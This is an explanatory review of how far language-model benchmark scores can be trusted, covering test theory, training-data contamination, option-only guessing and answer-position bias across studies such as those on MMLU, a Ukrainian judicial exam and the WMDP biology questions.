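# Benchmark reliability in language model evaluation: contamination, answer bias and the design of evaluation protocols

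## What must be true of a benchmark score before it can be trusted?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model on the items and report the percentage it answers correctly. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, covers 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. Readers usually take a score as evidence of a broader ability, such as knowing law or reasoning about mathematics. Psychologists worked out decades ago when such inferences are sound for human test-takers, and most of their findings also apply to language models.

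Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The score measures performance on the task according to the metric. A claim that it also measures the phenomenon needs separate support, and only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed offered evidence for such a claim.

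### Who relies on the scores

Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development because the tests are cheap and quick, and companies put the results in their launch announcements. High scores are worth a lot of money to them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation for a good result on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The review also lists legal uses of benchmarks. Under the EU AI Act, they are to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems (Article 15), and they help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (Article 51 and Annex XIII). The reviewers expect benchmarks to matter as well in the audits that European and British law requires of the largest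 online platforms. A distorted score could therefore lead to the wrong legal decision about a model.

The review covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Its compilers started from one well-known critique of benchmarks, followed the citations in both directions, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation of datasets to commercial pressure and the gaming of results. They kept papers whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks and left out most papers that introduce or apply one. The review can therefore show what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not how often it does.

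The count by Bean and colleagues is the better source on frequency, but it has limits. It covers conference papers and misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its most relevant finding here is that 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others had to guess whether a gap between two models was real.

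### The parts of an item, and how evaluators score it

Multiple choice is a common format. Some 40% of the benchmarks in that count used it at least in part, and 18.5% used nothing else. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, give the usual reasons: such items are easy to collect, fairly objective and open to automatic marking. They illustrate the format with an item much like this one:

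Which city is Japan's capital?
A. London  B. Tokyo  C. Washington  D. Beijing

The question text is the stem. Tokyo, the correct option, is the key, and the three wrong options are the distractors. The distractors are reasonable because all four options are capital cities. If the distractors were rivers, a reader could find the key without knowing anything about Japan.

Blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average, and this chance level inflates raw scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 80% corresponds to knowing about 73% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing only 20%. The chance level also helps evaluators interpret tests in which they have removed information from the prompt. On 1,000 four-option items, a pure guesser will score between roughly 22% and 28% about 95% of the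 time, so a model that scores well above that range still has some information about the answers.

There are two usual ways of finding out which option a model has chosen. The evaluator can let the model write and then look for a letter in its output. This is close to how people use the systems, but the output may contain no letter, or two, and the software that extracts the answer can misread it. The alternative is to leave the writing out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the evaluator can compute how probable each option is under the model and count the most probable as its answer. Cao and colleagues chose this route because it gives more stable results and cannot produce an answer outside the list. Their measure is perplexity:

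perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token) )

where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and each *p* is the probability of a token given everything before it. Lower perplexity means a likelier text. Dividing by *n* keeps long options from losing merely because they are long. One token with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and so do two tokens with probability 0.5 each, although their joint probability is only 0.25.

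Even then, the evaluator has to decide what text to score. They can list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or give the stem alone and compare the probabilities of the options' own words, as if each completed a sentence. Some formats combine the two approaches. Cho, So and Lee (2025) worked with all of these formats in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, and worried that a model's decision may depend more on the options than on its understanding of the question. They propose replacing the usual scores with one meant to isolate the question's effect by measuring how much including the question shifts the probabilities.

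A benchmark score depends on both the benchmark and the evaluation protocol. The protocol is everything that turns the benchmark's items into a reported number, including the choice of items, the prompt, the answer format, the scoring rule and the controls. Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either having made a mistake.

### Reliability and validity

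Reliability, in measurement theory, is how far a score repeats when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how far the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Classical test theory gives reliability an exact form, starting from the equation

*X* = *T* + *E*

in which *X* is the observed score, *T* the true score and *E* the error. "True" has a narrow sense here. As Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, set it out, *T* is the average score that one test-taker would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test under the same conditions, and *E* is whatever separates a particular result from that average. It follows that errors average zero and do not correlate with true scores, so across a group of test-takers the variances simply add up, and reliability is the true share of the total:

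reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = 1 − Var(*E*) / Var(*X*)

Nobody can observe *T*, but we can still find the reliability by giving the group a second version of the test with the same true scores, the same variance and uncorrelated errors. Whatever the two sets of results share is then due to *T*, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that, in AI evaluation, a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error.

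Because the formula includes the spread of true scores, a test's reliability depends on the group taking it, which for a benchmark is a set of models. Suppose random error has a variance of 1.6 squared percentage points, about what a 1,000-item test produces. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/101.6, or 0.98. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1/2.6, or 0.38. The same benchmark can therefore separate weak models from strong ones reliably but be a poor guide to the ranking of the top five.

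Whether a score can be trusted also depends on what the evaluator varied when testing its reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns of a related problem when one language model grades another's answers. If a single judge grades every answer under a single prompt, the data contain no variation due to the judge, so a reliability coefficient computed from them describes the set of answers, even though it appears to describe the judge. Benchmark scores can be misread in the same way. Running a model twice on identical prompts with its randomness switched off will give nearly perfect agreement, but this does not show how much the score would change with other items or another wording.

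Reliability puts a ceiling on validity. Let *Y* be any outside criterion, such as success at the real work a test is supposed to predict. Error in *X* does not correlate with *Y*, so only the true part of the score can contribute to the correlation, and

corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*T*, *Y*) × √reliability ≤ √reliability

since no correlation exceeds 1. A test with a reliability of 0.49 cannot correlate above 0.7 with anything. At zero reliability it predicts nothing at all, which is the sense in which validity needs reliability.

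A score can be highly reliable without being very valid. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, report on a 20-item depression questionnaire with an estimated reliability of 0.93. That limits its validity to about 0.96, but its correlation with a clinical diagnosis was 0.40, partly because a graded score can never match a yes-or-no diagnosis exactly. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the deliberately silly example of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence score and blood sugar. The sum is meaningless but highly reliable, because it will hardly change from one measurement to the next.

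Language model benchmarks often lack an observable criterion, since nobody can measure "mathematical reasoning" directly and compare it with a score. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adopts psychologists' method of looking at patterns among many tests. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). If all the scores correlate equally, the tests may be measuring a general skill at benchmarks.

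Noise complicates such comparisons because it weakens correlations. *A standard for test reliability in group research* restates Spearman's attenuation formula, in which the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.38 and their true scores correlate at 0.9, their observed correlation will be only 0.34.

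### Random error shrinks with more items and systematic error does not

The random error in a benchmark score is easy to estimate. If the items are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. With 10,000 items the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and adding more items can make it as small as needed.

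Now suppose that a model can answer 75% of such items without having seen them, but a fifth of the benchmark leaked into its training data and it has memorised all of the leaked answers. Its expected score is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100%, or 80%. Adding items does not remove the 5 extra points if the leaked share stays the same, but it does narrow the interval around the inflated score. At 1,000 items, the bottom of the interval is 2.5 points above the correct 75%. At 10,000, the interval runs from 79.2% to 80.8%, so a reader who trusts the error bars will be more confident in the wrong score.

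The reliability coefficient cannot reveal score inflation from leaked items. In classical test theory, the true score *T* is an average over repetitions of the same test, including its leaked items, so *T* includes the inflation. If the inflation is the same for every model, the coefficient does not change, but if it differs between models, as it will when only some have seen the test, it adds to the variance of *T* and raises the coefficient.

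Contamination can raise a benchmark's reliability while making its scores a worse measure of ability. Suppose the real ability of a group of models has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test has the error variance used above. Reliability is then 9/10.6, or 0.85, and scores correlate with ability at 0.92. If leaks inflate scores by amounts that vary between models with a standard deviation of 4 points and are unrelated to ability, reliability rises to 25/26.6, or 0.94, but the correlation with ability drops to 0.58.

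Averaging scores across many benchmarks reduces the effect of faults that vary independently from test to test, such as a confusingly worded question in one and a wrong answer key in another, but it does not remove a fault that pushes scores in the same direction on every test. For example, a model trained on a large scrape of the web may have seen several mathematics benchmarks, in which case its scores will agree with one another and all be too high. Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, many benchmarks together should give a good estimate of a capability even if each has problems, but this holds only when those problems are independent.

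### The faults, and a word with two meanings

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong with multiple-choice scores in this systematic way.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later.

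Selection bias is a preference for an option because of its position or label rather than its content. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a synthetic test called NonsenseQA to expose this bias. They found that models differ in whether they rely on the option's position, its letter, the pattern of correct answers in the worked examples, or some mixture of these.

A shortcut is a cue in the options that reveals the correct answer without requiring the ability the item is meant to test. For example, the correct option on an exam may be the only long, carefully qualified one. Shortcuts predate language models and also occur outside text. The review describes an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers then noticed that most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung. Without those images,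 the classifier's performance fell by more than 20%.

Answer bias is the tendency of models to choose the correct answer more often than chance when the question is missing. Unlike the other three, the term describes a result without specifying its cause. The bias could come from memorised items, shortcuts, or a tendency to choose option B on a test where B is correct too often.

Papers on these faults tend to say that they harm "reliability", using the word for both reliability and validity, which measurement theory keeps separate. Cao and colleagues write that answer bias "severely undermines the reliability of the evaluation conclusions", and Kearns counts contamination among the problems that affect the reliability of benchmarks. In the strict sense, both are describing problems of validity. The distinction matters in practice because longer tests and repeated runs help against noise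 but do nothing about a leaked answer key. Contamination is also hard to confirm from outside, as few developers publish their training data. Answer bias is much easier to look for, because an evaluator with only the benchmark and the model can delete the question stems and count how many questions the model still answers correctly.

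## How well do language models answer when the question is removed?

In an option-only test, an evaluator first runs the benchmark as usual and records the score. They then delete the stem from every item, keep the options unchanged, tell the model to pick the correct one, and mark the replies by the same rule. The share it gets right is its option-only accuracy. The item about Japan's capital would contain only London, Tokyo, Washington and Beijing. Nothing in that list favours Tokyo, so over many such items a model should do no better than chance. Some researchers use a slightly higher threshold, the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the letter that is correct most often.

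Evaluators differ in whether they tell the model that the question is missing. Cao and colleagues drop the question and keep only an instruction to select the correct answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tells the model to answer "just by using the choices and without access to the question". The difference matters most for chat models, which are further trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that these models may learn to reject an input that contains no question, which would hide any clues in the options, so they tested only base models, which have only learned to predict text. Later studies tested chat models with prompts that explain what is missing and got usable answers from nearly all of them.

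### Where the test comes from

This kind of test predates large language models. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, a Stanford dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs, its accuracy was 69.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%. On one other dataset, it beat the best published system, which read both sentences.

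The relative gains were largest on the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. For SNLI, crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels. Someone who has to invent many contradictions in a row may well reuse the same few words, which a classifier can learn to detect.

These baselines give a model far more opportunity to learn from the dataset than the modern test does. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the older procedure, which keeps only a chosen part of the input in both the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and then tests it. Such a model can learn a dataset's quirks from thousands of labelled examples. A language model in an option-only test gets a handful of examples or none, so it has to rely on its earlier training and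 the options themselves. A score well above chance is therefore more surprising.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options. The models ranged from the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The benchmarks were MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag, in which the model normally reads the start of a short passage and picks the most plausible continuation. Option-only accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. The largest gain over the baseline was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it picked the correct ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the start of the passage. Larger models tended to score higher.

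Their prompts included between 5 and 25 worked examples with answers, so the models may have picked up a pattern from the examples. The later test by Cao and colleagues included no examples.

### Seventeen base models on six benchmarks

Cao and colleagues tested 17 open base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They used the three benchmarks above, along with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and two Chinese exam collections, CMMLU and C-Eval. They used one prompt format throughout and scored every model by perplexity. The two conditions differed only in whether the prompt included the question.

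Without the question, the vast majority of the models still beat chance on every benchmark. InternLM-2.5-7B had the most extreme result, scoring 89.2% on HellaSwag with the start of the passage and 74.9% without it. Qwen2-72B exceeded 50% on four of the six benchmarks and scored 48.8% on MMLU and 43.9% on CMMLU. MMLU has over 10,000 items, so random error cannot explain a score that far above chance.

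Qwen2-72B is not typical. Across all 17 models, accuracy on ARC with only the answer options shown averaged 38.4%, about 13 points above chance. Cao and colleagues also stress that almost every model keeps more than half of its normal MMLU score without the question, but this comparison exaggerates the effect. LLaMA-2-7B scores only 42.6% on MMLU with the question, so random guessing, which would score 25%, would keep more than half of that. The comparison means more for Qwen2-72B, which scores 82.7% with the question and keeps 59% of that score without it, while guessing would keep 30%.

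Size alone does not predict how well a model answers when it sees only the options. On CMMLU, the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM-3 scores well below LLaMA-3-70B when both see the questions, but higher when both see only the options. LLaMA-3's option-only results on the Chinese benchmarks also differ greatly from its results on MMLU and ARC, and the 8-billion-parameter version chose the correct answer only 32% to 33% of the time on a selection of CMMLU subjects. Cao and colleagues take this as a hint that answer bias depends on a model's training data, and they go on to argue that this data included the test items. But a model that is weaker in Chinese would show the same contrast, because it would be worse at judging which Chinese option looks right.

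The averages also don't show how much scores differ between subjects. Without the question, Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on more than half of the MMLU subjects that Cao and colleagues plot, but every model stayed close to chance in algebra and logic. The options in those subjects are often bare numbers or variations on "true" and "false", which give a model little to recognise.

### Does step-by-step reasoning make it worse?

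Current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make them much better at exploiting the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in 285 subjects. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning. The prompts invited it to use "any strategy necessary".

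All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved option-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the question was included, in 25 combinations by one count in the paper and 27 by another. When Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini reason at greater length, its option-only accuracy rose only slightly. Models therefore seem to need little reasoning to use most of the information in the options.

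Their results on SuperGPQA are more worrying for anyone who reads a leaderboard. When they had to answer directly, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R) scored about the same with or without the question. A reader who saw only their normal scores could not have known how little the question contributed. When the models were allowed to reason, there was a clear gap between the two scores.

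### A judicial exam with recognisable answers

The benchmarks discussed so far are old and well known, so they may appear many times in models' training data. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applies the test to a less familiar benchmark, UA-JudgeExam. Its 11,990 four-option items come from the question bank that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges uses to examine candidates for the appellate courts. The Commission published the bank with its official answers in July 2024, and Ovcharov released the benchmark in August 2026.

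One item asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The options, in translation, are to exercise property rights in protected intellectual property, to dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, and to perform various everyday transactions. The third is correct, and "minor everyday transactions" is a phrase from the Civil Code, while "various everyday transactions" is not legal language. The first option also misstates the Code, which grants children personal non-property rights in their intellectual work. A reader who knows the Code could pick out the real provision without seeing the question.

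Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model from Anthropic, only the options of every item, in eight random orders. It chose the correct option 38.3% of the time. Its results on a smaller sample with the questions included imply that it would normally score roughly 65% on the whole bank. Simple rules do much worse than the model does without the questions. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and always answering A scores 28.9%. Searching for each option's opening words in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation finds the correct option for only 12.8% of items, because the search often matches several options or none.

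Haiku's correct answers were concentrated in a minority of items. It chose the correct option in all eight orders for 1,419 items, or 11.8% of the bank, and in none of them for 3,517. These counts show that Haiku responds consistently to the content of the options, but not that it favours the correct one. Eight independent random guesses would all be correct for only about 0.2 items, but a model that always chose the same option regardless of order, for reasons unrelated to the truth, would be right all eight times on a quarter of the items and wrong all eight times on the rest. The evidence that Haiku favours correct options is its average accuracy of 38.3%. On a bank this large, that is far above the 25% expected by chance, and it cannot come from a preference for one position because the order kept changing.

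Stronger models can identify more correct answers from the options alone. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could guess and tested other models on the remaining 8,128. Without the question, GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, while most of the weaker models scored about what their preferences for certain answer positions would produce. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Across five versions tested on 400 of these items, GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4%, and Amazon's Nova Pro always stayed at chance.

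Results on the same 400 items also confirm that reasoning helps less when the question is missing. With the question, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5%, a clear improvement. Without the question, its score rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which is too small a change to distinguish from noise in a sample this size.

Nobody has tested Ukrainian lawyers on the answer options without the questions. If they also chose the correct answer 38% of the time, we would learn more from the result about how examiners write wrong answers than about language models.

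### Why LEXam returns chance

Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a benchmark that other researchers built from Swiss university law exams, and got a very different result. On its 1,655 four-option items, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the question and Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2%. Without the question, both models scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

Both benchmarks test law, so the difference comes from how their items are built. A LEXam stem lists several numbered legal statements and asks which are correct, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii" or "none of the statements". The median LEXam option is 9 characters long and the longest is 33, while the median in the Ukrainian bank is 42. Without the stem, "i and iii" refers to nothing, so legal knowledge does not help a model choose an answer. The near-chance results in algebra and logic fit the same explanation,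 since an option that is only a number also means little without its question.

Ovcharov concludes that LEXam is immune by construction, which is a slight overstatement because combinations of statements can also leak the answer. If three of four options include statement i, a guesser can assume that statement i is true and discard the fourth. The two models evidently gained nothing from such patterns in LEXam, but another exam in the same format might be less carefully balanced. The comparison also checks the test itself, since the procedure would have to be flawed if models scored above chance on options with no content.

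A benchmark can be flawed even if a model scores no better than chance when part of the input is removed. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together revealed the label, though neither did so alone. A model that saw only one of the two sentences could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could get everything right without understanding either. They found a milder case in a real dataset, SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1% and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although that noun would be almost useless to a person. In multiple-choice tests, the clearest parallel is a model that has memorised which answer goes with which question, since it may need to see the question to recall the answer.

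### An audit of a hazardous-knowledge benchmark

Option-only accuracy also matters for safety testing. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of four-option questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. The questions cover material close to the dangerous facts without stating them. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

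*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies whether filtering training data can keep hazardous biology knowledge out of a model. It also tests how well models answer the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions when shown only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B chose the correct option for 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the items, respectively. All three were correct on the same 405 items, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, that overlap would have been only about 14%, so the models were largely responding to the same features of the items. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark was released.

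The researchers then compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, separating the 405 guessable items from the other 868. The second row of the table gives their results for the weaker of two filters.

| Training data | All items | Guessable items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered model scores 16 points above chance on the full benchmark, so it still seems to know a fair amount of hazardous biology. But its margin is only 9 points on the items that at least one of the three models failed to guess. A developer who looked only at the total score could therefore underestimate how well the filter worked.

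### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

A model may know the answers to many of the items it can guess without the question, so subtracting its score without the question from its full score can underestimate its ability. On HellaSwag, InternLM-2.5-7B scores 89.2% with the question and 74.9% without it. Concluding that it understands only 14.3% of the passages would assume that it does not know the answer to any item it can guess.

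A small change to the formula for blind guessing shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and, instead of guessing the rest blindly, falls back on the options. If it does as well there as it does without the question, getting a share *b* right, then

full score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *b*

If the options gave nothing away, *b* would be 1/4, so the amount by which they inflate the full score is

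inflation = (1 − *k*) × (*b* − 1/4)

Informative options narrow the gap between strong and weak models. For example, two models might both have an option-only accuracy of 55%. The first knows 80% of the answers and scores 91%, but would score 85% if the options were uninformative. The second knows 20% and scores 64%, but would score 40% with uninformative options. The informative options add 6 points to the first model's score and 24 to the second's, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 27. Subtracting option-only accuracy from each score would give abilities of 36% and 9%, which are both too low.

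With the figures from Cao and colleagues, the formula implies that InternLM-2.5-7B's score on HellaSwag is inflated by about 21 points and Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU by about 8 points. These are rough estimates because they depend on two doubtful assumptions.

The first assumption is that a model is no more likely to have the knowledge needed to answer guessable items than other items. The Ukrainian example suggests otherwise, since spotting a false legal provision takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. The hazardous-biology audit also suggests otherwise. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered the model's score on the guessable items by 16.5 points, which should not have happened if cues in the wording were enough to solve them. Such cues may still help, because the filtered model kept about two thirds of its margin over chance on those items and only half on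 the others. To the extent that models can guess mainly the answers they already know, the formula overstates the inflation.

The second assumption is that a model uses the cues in the options whenever it does not know the answer. It may behave differently when it also has the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this in language inference. They collected examples that a simple model had labelled correctly from a cue, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct and a model relying on the hypothesis alone would get it wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and the edited one has it carrying her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction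 to entailment.

Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such edits and gave them to a model trained on the complete, flawed dataset. For most kinds of edit, the model chose the new label about three quarters of the time or more, so it was usually using the context even though it could have scored well without it. When the edit changed "neutral" to "entailment", however, it chose the new label only 42% of the time. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof. Their model was small by today's standards and trained for this one task, so the 75% figure may not apply to large language models. An evaluator can use the same method on multiple-choice questions by keeping the four options, rewriting the question so that a previously wrong option becomes correct, and counting how often the model still picks the old answer.

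## How much of a score comes from favouring an answer position?

A model that ignores the content of the options can still beat 25% on a four-option test if the correct answer is most often in the position the model favours. On the Ukrainian judges' exam, always answering A scores 28.9%. An evaluator therefore has to work out how much of an option-only score a preference for one position would produce before treating that score as evidence that the model recognises correct answers. The same preference can also distort ordinary scores, because a model may fall back on it when it has the question but is unsure of the answer.

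In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed how strong these preferences can be. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA (a five-option test of everyday knowledge), first with the answers in their original order and then with the correct answer in the same position in every question. On MMLU, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher than LLaMA in the original order but 3 points lower when the correct answer was always A.

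The effect on the original score was much smaller than these swings suggest. LLaMA's average over the four placements is 53.4%, almost the same as its original score. The paper gives MMLU results for six models in all four placements, and each model's average is within 1 point of its original score. We would expect this if MMLU spreads its correct answers fairly evenly over the four letters, since a model then loses in some positions what it gains in others.

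Rankings are more fragile, because models with similar scores can easily trade places. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues ranked 11 models on MMLU and then made small changes to the test, such as putting every correct answer at B or replacing the answer letters with rare symbols. Some models moved by as many as eight places.

### Letters or places

In the usual format, option A always comes first, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two. For each letter, they computed the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer had that letter, then used the standard deviation of these accuracies to measure the imbalance. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels, so that B might label the first option or the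 last, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its choice.

They concluded that selection bias comes mainly from the label tokens, with a smaller and less regular contribution from position. However, when the labels were removed, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and Falcon-40B still had a marked preference, and the imbalance of two LLaMA-2 models grew slightly on MMLU and ARC. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options together with their labels, the change in bias varied so much between models that they called this kind of evidence inconclusive.

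A more recent experiment points towards position, rather than the label, as the cause. Ovcharov changed the labels in the option-only version of the judges' exam from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters and then to digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If it were avoiding the token "A", that rate should have changed with the label. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which was 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits.

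These findings conflict less than they seem to. A Cyrillic letter or a digit still marks an option as the first in a familiar series, so a model biased against first labels of any kind would behave the same way in all three versions. Zheng and colleagues also tried digits, and GPT-3.5's imbalance only fell from 5.5 to 3.8. The big drop came when they removed the labels, which Ovcharov did not try. An evaluator can correct a score without knowing whether the label or the position causes the bias, because each letter always has the same position in a normal test.

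### Subtracting what the habit would earn

Suppose that a model chooses positions without regard to what the options say. Its expected score then depends only on how often it picks each position and how often the key is there:

habit score = Σ (share of answers at position *j*) × (share of keys at position *j*)

Ovcharov applied this to the 8,128 items left after removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess. The key is at A in 29.0% of these items, at B in 24.5%, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%. Without the question, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B answers A 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. Multiplying and adding gives

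0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 = 0.286

or 0.287 with unrounded shares. The model's actual option-only accuracy is 0.292, so its habit accounts for nearly all of it.

| Model | Option-only accuracy | Habit score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
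| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |

Llama has a higher raw score than DeepSeek R1, but after correction for position preference, DeepSeek gets slightly more information from the options. The correction can also work in a model's favour. Sonnet rarely chooses A, the most common position for the correct answer, so comparing its score with the 25% chance baseline understates how much information it gets from the options.

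A model that chose answers by position alone could score no higher than the majority baseline, which is 29.0% on this set (always answering A). GPT-5.6 and Gemini score far above that, so favouring a position cannot explain most of their success.

### Putting the key in every position

The habit score has to be estimated from a model's answers, some of which may depend on what the options say. Ovcharov avoided this problem in another test by placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn while keeping the wrong options in the same order.

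Let *q*₁ to *q*₄ be the probabilities that a model chooses each position, and suppose that its choice does not depend on the options' content. With the key in position *j*, the model is right exactly when it chooses *j*, so its accuracy is *q*ⱼ. It must always choose one of the four positions, so

accuracy₁ + accuracy₂ + accuracy₃ + accuracy₄ = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ = 1

A model that ignores the content of the options and chooses A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each would score 60% if the correct answer were always placed at A, 20% at B, and 10% at C or D. The average of these four scores is 25%, as it would be for any other set of position preferences. If a model's average is clearly above 25%, it must be using the content of the options.

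Ovcharov gave 400 of the remaining items to three models without the questions and measured their accuracy with the key in each of the four positions. Amazon's Nova Pro averages 27.1% across the positions, with a 95% interval of 23.9% to 30.4%, which is compatible with guessing at 25%. Sonnet's accuracy ranges from 12.2% with the key in first place to 65.0% with the key in last place, so it has a strong position bias, but its average of 35.7% shows that it also uses the content of the options. GPT-5.6 has almost no preference for any position and averages 50.2%.

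A sum near 1 shows that a model has no useful information about the key, but not that it ignores the options. A model that always chose the longest option would be using the content, yet its accuracies would still sum to 1 if the key were the longest option in exactly a quarter of the items.

### Two kinds of instability

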